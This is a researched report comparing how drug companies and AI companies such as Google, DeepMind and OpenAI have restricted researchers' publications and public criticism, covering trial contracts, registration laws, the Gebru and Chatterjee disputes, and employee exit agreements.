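Peter Rost, unlike Dong and Olivieri, worked for the company he criticised. He was a marketing vice-president at Pfizer when he told a congressional hearing in September 2004 that Americans were dying because they could not afford their medicines, and that Congress should stop delaying a vote on importing cheaper drugs. He repeated his case in the *New York Times* and appeared on *60 Minutes*. His argument did not rely on confidential information. Pfizer told Congress in a letter that he had "no qualifications to speak on importation" and no responsibilities in that area.

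Pfizer did not dismiss Rost until December 2005, fifteen months after the hearing. The delay is poor evidence of tolerance, because Rost had unusual protection. In June 2003 he had filed a sealed lawsuit alleging that Pharmacia, which Pfizer had just bought, had defrauded the government by illegally marketing a growth hormone. Pfizer later said it had meant to cut his job after the merger and had kept him only because it knew about the suit. The suit became public in November 2005, a month before his dismissal.

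It is also unclear whether Pfizer punished Rost at work for what he said in public. Pfizer reassigned nearly all of his 60 staff in 2003, a year before he spoke out, and left him earning $600,000 a year for what he described as essentially no work. Pfizer said he started criticising it only after it refused him a $10 million severance package. Rost sued for wrongful dismissal and lost, because the judge found that Pfizer had decided to fire him before it learned of his whistleblowing. It is hard to infer from this how Pfizer would have treated an ordinary employee with the same opinion and no lawsuit.

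### What the contracts allowed

In a 2006 article in JAMA, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined how common constraints on publication were in company-initiated trials. They studied 88 protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved, and found constraints in 40 of the 44 from 1994 and 1995 and in 41 of the 44 from 2004. In half of the trials, the sponsor could have prevented publication. None of the articles from the earlier trials mentioned the constraints.

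*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample of 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, approved between 2000 and 2003 by six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86 percent) gave the company a right to disapprove a manuscript or at least to review it. The wording was often too ambiguous to separate the two rights, so Kasenda and colleagues counted them together. The 86 percent therefore includes companies that could only review a paper before submission as well as companies that could stop it. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators how often companies used these powers.

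Readers of the resulting articles seldom learned about these agreements. Kasenda and colleagues could read the agreements in the protocols of 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles did not mention them. In 18 others, the authors suggested there were no constraints when the protocol contained some.

For *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) obtained documents for 42 trials approved in Denmark in 2012 and 2013. Of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry, 29 (91 percent) had explicit constraints on publication, about the same share as in the Danish protocols of the mid-1990s. The company could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials, and investigators had to comply with its comments in 13. The consent forms for trials with constraints never mentioned them to patients.

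Universities described their own standards as much stricter. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed 122 American medical schools in 2004 and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the next year. Of the 107 that took part, about 85 percent said they would not approve a contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results should be published. This is consistent with the studies of protocols, since a school can refuse a veto and still accept review and delay, and the protocols came from other countries. But such surveys record what administrators believe they would do. After the Olivieri dispute became public, the University of Toronto stated that its policy would not have allowed her contract, but the CAUT inquiry found that this was untrue.

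Contracts also don't capture the delays that researchers impose on themselves. In a survey of about 2,100 academic life scientists that JAMA published alongside Dong's paper, almost 20 percent had held back results for more than six months. Of those, 28 percent said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* says this category was meant to include both self-censorship and delays that sponsors demanded.

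### Remedies from outside

Medical journals had some power over drug companies because a paper in a respected journal helps sell a drug. In September 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not publish studies done under terms that gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. Editors could ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

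The rule had two weaknesses. Editors usually see the manuscript and the authors' declarations, not the contract, and the 18 misleading articles that Kasenda and colleagues found show that those declarations are not always reliable. Editors also can't do anything about a paper that a company stops before submission. The Danish protocols of 2004, written about three years after the announcement, were as restrictive as the older ones.

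Trial registration deals with the missing papers. From July 2005, the same committee required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient, and to state the main outcome they planned to measure. Outsiders can then notice when the results of a finished trial were never published, or when the article reports a different outcome from the one planned.

In a 2015 article in *PLoS ONE*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Registration became a requirement for such trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. The most likely explanation is that researchers who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer choose whichever one came out well. But other things changed over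 the same decades, including ordinary treatment, which improved and so became harder to beat.

Many researchers were slow to comply with trial registration requirements. In a 2009 JAMA study, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 trial articles and found that fewer than half of the trials had been adequately registered. In 31 percent of the adequately registered trials, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones.

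Congress went further in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. For many drug and device trials, the law requires a summary of the results on the public register, generally within a year of completion, whether or not anyone writes a paper. The penalty for failing to comply can reach $10,000 a day. The sponsor normally has to report the results itself, so disclosure doesn't depend on an investigator willing to take the risk of publishing them.

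Compliance was poor at first. Monique Anderson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that 13 percent of 13,327 trials had posted results within a year, and 38 percent had posted them by 2013. Compliance improved after detailed regulations took effect in 2017. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* by Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that 41 percent of 4,209 trials due to report did so on time, and 64 percent did so at all. Companies complied more often than universities, perhaps because they have departments that handle reporting. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021, so for more than a decade there was little risk of a fine.

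Antidepressants provide the best test of whether journal readers got a more accurate picture. Companies that want a drug approved must give the FDA the results of their trials, including the failures. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the agency, and his colleagues compared its files with the journals and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. The study covered 74 trials of 12 drugs. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 it had judged failures or doubtful, 3 were published as such, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51 percent by the FDA's analysis. The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the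 full set of trials did.

Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis in *PLoS Medicine* in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half of the trials were negative. Journals reported nearly half of those negative trials transparently, compared with roughly one in ten for the older drugs, but the rest were still missing or misreported. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect had also shrunk by about half. Four drugs are a small sample, and the study could not separate the effects of registration, the 2007 law and the editors' rules.

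### Bias that publication does not remove

A company can let researchers publish every paper and still get the evidence it wants. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions favourable to the sponsor's product (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51) and 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness (1.19 to 1.37). Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

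Differences in trial quality, as measured by standard checks such as whether patients were properly randomised, did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on these checks, and better on keeping participants and researchers unaware of who received which treatment. Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies prefer to run large trials of drugs they already expect to work. But even a perfectly conducted trial can be designed around a question whose answer is bound to favour the sponsor.

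Two researchers at Boots, the maker of Synthroid, followed healthy volunteers for 48 hours and reported a difference in absorption between Synthroid and a competitor. Nobody had suppressed anything in the paper, but its design made it uninformative about the patients who take the drug. Those patients are not healthy volunteers, and the hormone has a half-life of more than seven days. The FDA objected when the company used the study to claim that Synthroid was superior.

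Companies can also choose which study to emphasise. When Apotex applied for licences to sell deferiprone, it presented a short safety trial at other sites as its pivotal evidence. Unlike Olivieri's trials, that trial had not measured liver iron and examined liver tissue in all patients at the start. Olivieri had found the two risks through those measurements. An investigator's right to publish is also less useful if the company can stop the study early, because no more data will be collected. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that the sponsor could end the trial for any reason in 23 of their 42 cases. Apotex used this power in May 1996.

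The company may also write the paper. In 2008, Joseph Ross and colleagues reported in JAMA on documents from lawsuits over Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). The documents showed that Merck employees and hired writers had prepared manuscripts and then recruited academics to appear as authors. A right to publish does not prevent this practice, called ghostwriting, because the academics are free to publish and choose to lend their names. Half of the medical schools in Mello's survey would have let a sponsor draft the manuscript, with the investigators free to suggest changes. Open co-authorship is more honest but also gives the company a say in the text. Sixty-seven percent of the articles that Kasenda and colleagues examined had at least one company employee as an author.

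### How far the lesson carries

Universities learned to settle publication rights with sponsors before a study's results are known. Toronto changed its policy in March 2001, and most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay a paper only for a limited time, usually under six months. Dong's university already had a rule protecting publication, but it abandoned her when the possible damages looked large. Olivieri had signed a contract restricting publication, which her university's rules allowed, yet she made her findings public sooner than Dong did, mainly because the two differed in the legal help they could count on and the risk they were prepared to take. A right to publish is therefore most useful when someone with money has promised in advance to defend the researcher who uses it.

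The remedies that did not rely on individual researchers seem to have achieved more, but they depended on features of drug research that AI lacks. Turner could count the missing trials because a regulator had a file on each one. No public register lists the tests that AI companies run on their models, so outsiders cannot count the ones that go unpublished. Registration also suits an experiment with one planned outcome better than it suits exploratory work, which makes up much of AI research. Olivieri had a stronger claim to speak than an AI researcher who thinks a release date is unwise, because she was obliged to warn her patients.

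Dong and Olivieri were each trying to report a result. Only Rost argued in public against his employer's position. None of these reforms would have helped him, because they protect or require the release of data, and he was offering an opinion.

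## How do AI companies decide which papers may appear?

An AI company employs the researchers who write its papers, so it can stop a paper by withholding approval. Flint Laboratories needed a contract clause to control Betty Dong's thyroid study because she worked for a university. Most of what outsiders know about AI companies' decisions comes from disputes at Google between 2020 and 2022, which made internal emails, drafts and court filings public.

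### The path of a draft

In 2020, Google asked its scientists, on internal webpages, to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before researching certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Authors sent in their drafts for approval, and Google asked for two weeks to read them. Reviewers normally looked for accidental disclosures, such as trade secrets. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, who wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". After approval, authors could submit the paper to a conference, whose own referees judged the science.

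Others inside the company read the paper with different concerns. Lawyers look for sentences that someone could use in court, such as an admission that a model reproduces copyrighted books. Communications staff think about how a newspaper would report the paper. Product managers may object to criticism of something they sell. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) quotes a Google employee who saw more resistance "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". A reviewer worried about misuse may ask the authors to leave out details that would help an attacker.

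Any of these people can delay a draft. The big AI conferences usually take submissions once a year, so a reviewer who is a few days late can delay a paper by months. Sometimes a team doesn't answer. Gebru complained that she had told the public relations and policy staff about her paper before writing it, and that in two months they only asked her for updates. Another Google paper took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. Approval can also be reversed, as Gebru's was.

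### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. Mitchell and other members of the team joined as co-authors. Google was already using its own language model, BERT, to help interpret search queries.

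The draft, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had 128 references and no new experiments. It argued that training large language models uses a great deal of energy, citing an earlier estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one unusually energy-intensive method. It also argued that nobody can check the models' huge collections of training text for racist or abusive material, that the models draw effort away from better approaches, and that fluent text can fool people. Simonite reports that Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring.

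Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, knew about Gebru's project and wrote to her in October that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She submitted the draft for internal review on October 7 and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called her to a meeting at short notice and gave her about a week to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

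Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send to her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the anonymous reviewers thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru replied with six pages of questions and asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia then asked her to confirm that the authors would either withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it.

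On December 1 Gebru emailed Google an offer to take her name off the paper if the company told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave after a handover. In a second email that day, to an internal list for women and their allies, she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". Platformer published the full text of that email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The next day Kacholia refused the conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once, saying that parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

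Google says Gebru resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. She had offered to leave on a date they would agree on, but Google chose the date without her, so calling it a resignation is too favorable to Google.

Dean told staff that he rejected the paper because its authors had allowed one day for a review that requires two weeks, and because they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Staff who organised a protest letter answered the complaint about timing with figures from Google's review system, which showed that most reviews took place just before the deadline and 41 percent took place after it. Because so many authors broke the two-week rule, breaking it is a weak reason for withdrawing one paper, unless Google was also withdrawing the others.

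The scientific objection was better founded. Dean later told staff that the authors had cited data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". In a 2021 paper on carbon emissions, the computer scientist David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the highest estimate was 88 times too high for training in Google's own data centres. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. Authors normally correct a bad figure, and she had asked what to change. The conference's referees accepted her paper.

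Bender, who had tenure, gave the draft to journalists and spoke to them on the record. She asked them not to name the other Google authors, for fear of repercussions, and worried about a chilling effect on AI ethics research.

Mitchell believed discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal, and she used a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had taken confidential business documents out of the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Google did not give the paper as a reason for firing her, but she probably would not have collected the files without the dispute over it. A version of the paper published that January listed "Shmargaret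 Shmitchell" among the authors, because Google had ordered Mitchell to remove her name.

### "Strike a positive tone"

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its standard review of papers. Three employees said the added review began in June 2020. It covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through it.

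In at least three cases, Google reviewers asked authors not to show the company's technology in a bad light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what users of services such as YouTube see next. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that the software can promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead described the software's potential to promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors removed every reference to Google products.

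Another paper showed that an attacker can get a language model to repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. In February 2021, one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues about edits by Google's lawyers. He wrote that the lawyers had replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

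Google's explanation makes sense for a word like "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it is less clear how a scientist's concern could be legally inaccurate. Still, Google published the paper with its central result, and Dean counted more than 200 Google papers on responsible AI in the year before. A handful of cases are documented, and they became public because the authors were angry about them.

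### What Google changed

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules, and Ghahramani told staff that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Google promised to introduce a questionnaire by mid-year to assess a project's risks and guide researchers through review. The company expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

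Dean also apologised for not handling Gebru's exit with more sensitivity. CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reported that human resources staff would review such departures in future. Marian Croak, a vice-president, took charge of ten teams working on responsible AI.

These changes made the process easier to follow but gave authors no more power. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. None of the announced measures let scientists appeal to someone outside the management that had refused their paper, an issue that became central to the next big dispute.

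### A critique of Google's own paper

Where the large components of a computer chip are placed affects its speed and power use, and engineers can take weeks to decide on a layout. In April 2020 Google researchers led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini released a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) on a new method that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. Dean was the most senior author. *Nature* published a later version in June 2021.

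Satrajit Chatterjee managed a Google team that had to assess whether the method could become a product. His account comes from *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), a court filing whose allegations he swore to but no trial has tested. His team found that commercial software was competitive with Google's method. He alleges that Google's researchers adjusted their method for each design but ran the commercial tools on default settings, and counted one tool's failed runs as losses. Even so, variants of Google's method won only 13 of 20 comparisons. Meanwhile, Google was discussing a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip-software company, and Chatterjee thought the results were exaggerated and might mislead that company.

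He and several colleagues then wrote a critique, "Stronger Baselines", with outside scientists. They reported that an academic program produced layouts with 26 percent better wire length than Google's method, using about 100,000 times less computation. Simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the improvements, also did better than Google's. One co-author, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, had earlier taken his name off related work at the request of his manager, who had helped write the *Nature* paper.

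The authors asked for permission to publish in November 2021. Jay Yagnik, a vice-president who reported to Dean, set up a committee to decide. Its chairman also worked under Dean. Chatterjee objected that people who answered to an author of the criticised paper could not judge the critique independently, but Yagnik refused to appoint anyone else. The committee rejected the paper on March 23, 2022. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board, and Google fired him. His complaint dates the firing to May 23, but the court file shows that he had already sued by May 6. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) dates it to March.

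Google told the *New York Times* that it had checked the critique's technical claims and that the paper did not meet its standards. It had warned Chatterjee in writing in 2021 about what it called baseless accusations of fraud, and Goldie and Mirhoseini described his complaints as a campaign of misinformation. People who believed their work was honest had reason to be angry at the word "fraud". But Google could have disciplined Chatterjee for the accusations and still published the paper's measurements.

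After he left, someone leaked a draft of the critique, but he denies that it was him. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method from the paper and the released code, and in 2023 found that it did not outperform existing tools. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) rejected the scepticism as unfounded in *That Chip Has Sailed*. The Google side complained that the San Diego group had left out pre-training (letting the program practise on other chips first) and used too little computing power. The group reran the comparison with pre-training and more computing power. On three public chip designs, a commercial tool produced wiring 8 to 30 percent shorter than the rebuilt Google method did.

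*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated, then removed it a year later and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the company used the method in three generations of its own AI chips. That shows the method works but not that it beats the alternatives, and Google has not published results on the public designs. Outside tests have so far favoured Chatterjee on the engineering, but they can't establish whether anyone committed fraud.

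In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed Chatterjee's claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation to proceed. Google had argued that the case was an internal matter because it was a disagreement between scientists. The judge replied that a personnel matter can also involve a report of suspected illegality. Chatterjee's lawyers said they were not suing over the refusal to publish. His case is that he reported what he believed was fraud to his superiors. California law protects such reports, but an engineer who merely thought the *Nature* paper was wrong would not have had that claim.

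### DeepMind's embargo

In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with the lab where Gebru had worked. On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that the combined lab had made it much harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* reproduces the opening of the report. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules, which required several approvals and placed a six-month embargo on some papers. The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic.

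Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind had reportedly held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A current employee told the *Financial Times* that managers had feared the paper about OpenAI would look like retaliation against a rival.

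DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, saying it gave the affected company time to fix a flaw and then published. DeepMind did not dispute that the rules had changed, but the evidence for the claims about individual papers is weaker, since they come from unnamed people and outsiders have not seen the drafts.

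Restrictions of this kind seem to have spread. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observed in January 2026 that AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas. The restrictions may also make it harder for companies to recruit and keep staff. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers thought the tighter publication rules might have made the lab less attractive. The timing fits that explanation, but rivals were also offering enormous pay packages, and a quarter of the people who had left in the previous year went to Anthropic, which withholds much of its own research.

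### OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and later advised its executives on their readiness for more powerful AI, left in October 2024, partly because of publication review. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and examined its output "from so many different angles", that he could not publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy on them, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to work on industry-wide problems, and found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

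His account is persuasive because he had little to gain from it. He still recommended working at OpenAI and hoped to finish a paper with the company after leaving. He described reviewers slowly accumulating, any of whom might have a sensible objection, and did not accuse anyone of suppressing a particular result.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, gave a harsher account in an interview with Fortune (2024). He estimated that about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. He described a chilling effect on colleagues who wanted to publish on the risks of such AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. He had left because he no longer trusted the company, and he was describing a general pressure, so his account is weaker evidence than a rejected draft with the reviewers' comments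 would be.

When Brundage left, OpenAI moved the economists in his group under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, one of the team's researchers, resigned in September 2025. He wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four people who said that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures.

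OpenAI denied this, and said it had only expanded the team's scope to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish on "hard subjects". According to WIRED, he argued that OpenAI had to take responsibility for outcomes as a leading company in the field. Both accounts could be true, because a team can take on more subjects and still become reluctant to publish an estimate of how many people will lose their jobs. Kwon's argument gives a company a reason to pair bad news with a remedy, which may delay a paper for a long time if no remedy is ready.

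### Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Anthropic

Outsiders know less about who reviews drafts at these four companies because fewer public disputes have exposed the process. Microsoft Research had a reputation for keeping its scientists relatively isolated from the business. Gebru worked there in 2018, when she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis software, including Microsoft's, was less accurate for women with dark skin. She had not given her bosses much warning. According to Simonite, a product manager questioned her about the study, and the lab then promoted a newspaper article about it on its homepage. This reflects well on Microsoft in 2018, before it had invested billions in OpenAI.

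Meta's research lab, FAIR, built its reputation on open publication under Yann LeCun. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that Meta had added another layer of review for FAIR's papers, which angered some staff. Apple had been very secretive, but in December 2016 its head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced at a conference that its researchers could publish.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research on making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It publishes much of its safety research. This rule is based on subject matter and does not specify who decides whether to publish a safety paper that also reveals how to build a better model, or that embarrasses the company.

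### Competition, safety or reputation?

Anthropic's rule would look much the same to outsiders if the company only wanted to keep its methods from OpenAI. OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Readers cannot tell which reason would have been enough on its own.

The motives are easier to distinguish by what a company removes. Suppose a researcher finds a trick that makes a chatbot reveal private data. A company worried about competitors has little reason to hide it, since the trick does not help anyone build a better chatbot. A company worried about safety would delay the paper until engineers had fixed the flaw, warn other developers, and perhaps leave out the exact instructions. A company worried about its reputation might publish the whole method but remove its product's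 name and soften the language. The edits Carlini described mostly fit the last pattern, since removing the word "dangers" does not make an attack harder.

DeepMind's six-month embargo looks like protection against competitors, because a new method loses much of its value to them in that time. The delay can also protect the company's reputation, since a newer model may have replaced the one the paper criticises. Papers showing that Gemini is weaker than a rival give competitors no method to copy. If a company withholds such papers for "competitive" reasons because customers could switch, it is protecting sales by hiding its product's weaknesses. An estimate of job losses is also hard to copy or misuse, so if OpenAI did hold one back, the likelier explanations are reputation, lobbying or doubts about the quality of the work.

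Companies often cite quality as the reason for rejecting a paper, as Google did with both Gebru and Chatterjee, and sometimes they are right. Their claim can be tested by checking whether they hold flattering papers to the same standard. Chatterjee told Google's chief executive that there was reason to believe the *Nature* paper had skipped the normal approval process. If Google's records confirmed that, its claim to have rejected his critique on quality alone would be much less credible.

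Such records would be more conclusive than any number of interviews with former staff. A useful log would give the date of each submission, the main result, the department that objected, its reason, and the text before and after. An outside researcher could then compare favourable and unfavourable papers with similar amounts of technical detail, and check whether embargoed papers were ever published. If safety were the motive, the log should also include cases where the company passed withheld findings to developers or regulators who could act on them. The closest substitute so far is leaked drafts, which tend to come from the worst cases.

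In 2021 some founding editors of a journal on AI ethics proposed that industry authors disclose who had vetted their work and how. With that disclosure, readers of the recommendation paper would have known that a manager had asked for a positive tone. But it would not have helped them learn about "Stronger Baselines", because Google never allowed that paper to reach a journal.

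## What do AI companies allow staff to say in public?

A researcher whose company blocks their paper can still try to speak publicly about the company. The risk depends on their employment contract, the staff handbook and any exit agreement, almost none of which AI companies publish. Much of what outsiders know about these terms goes back to May 2024, when a journalist obtained the documents that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

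### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit-sharing units, which "vested" once an employee had worked long enough to earn them. For some employees, these units were worth more than everything else they owned. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose their vested units if they did not sign a release. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no time limit and barred them from revealing that the clause existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the safety researcher who later described a chilling effect on OpenAI's publications, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

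OpenAI could also apply pressure without cancelling anything. Because it was a private company, former employees could normally sell their units only in sales it organised. Documents Piper published a few days later showed that OpenAI could exclude them from these sales. In two cases she reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision allowing it and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents in April 2023 that authorised taking back vested equity. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, but someone at the company had deliberately written that power into the documents.

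Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

The secrecy term had made the clause more harmful. If a former safety researcher did not criticize OpenAI, listeners could not tell whether that person was satisfied or bound by the clause, and they did not know to ask.

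Anthropic soon faced a similar allegation. Someone citing private information alleged online that it had asked at least some staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Several current and former employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, partly confirmed the allegation. He said the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June. He added that anyone who had signed such a term was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

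OpenAI had released most people from the non-disparagement clause entirely, whereas McCandlish's promise covered only safety. A former employee who criticized Anthropic's lobbying would still have risked a lawsuit. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will manage dangerous models. The company said it would not impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Few AI companies have published any promise about public criticism. Anthropic's commitment restricts only what its contracts can require, so the company could still discipline an employee for a post without breaking it.

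### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments. First, they would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money. Second, they would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, they would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise risk-related concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against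 people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Reports to the hotline go to OpenAI's own compliance staff, but the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and independent experts. No leading company is known to have adopted all four commitments as written. Companies have made the clearest progress on non-disparagement clauses.

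A company would find the commitment on confidential information the hardest to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed and the company could not take back a secret once it was out. When OpenAI (2026) announced a new policy on raising concerns, it repeated that confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

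### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI has published more of its rules than its competitors have. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) dealt mainly with misconduct, and covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law or a company policy. If an employee merely disagreed with a product launch or the company's strategy, OpenAI would pass the complaint to the team responsible for the decision. Staff could report to government agencies, but the policy didn't cover speaking to the public.

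OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) is 13 pages long and more generous. An "AI Safety Concern" is now any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no one has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in testing and in the launch process. Retaliation now includes subtler treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone. Staff can report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and OpenAI has added Congress and the California Attorney General to its examples of such authorities.

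OpenAI's policy specifically protects "internal discussion, disagreement, and debate". OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is sensible advice for an organisation that has to make decisions, but most public dissent is disagreement of this kind. A researcher may accept that the company debated a release properly and still think the public should hear the case against it.

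OpenAI's compliance staff review a safety concern with experts on the subject. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. They may also conclude that it involves a business decision that the right people have already considered. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

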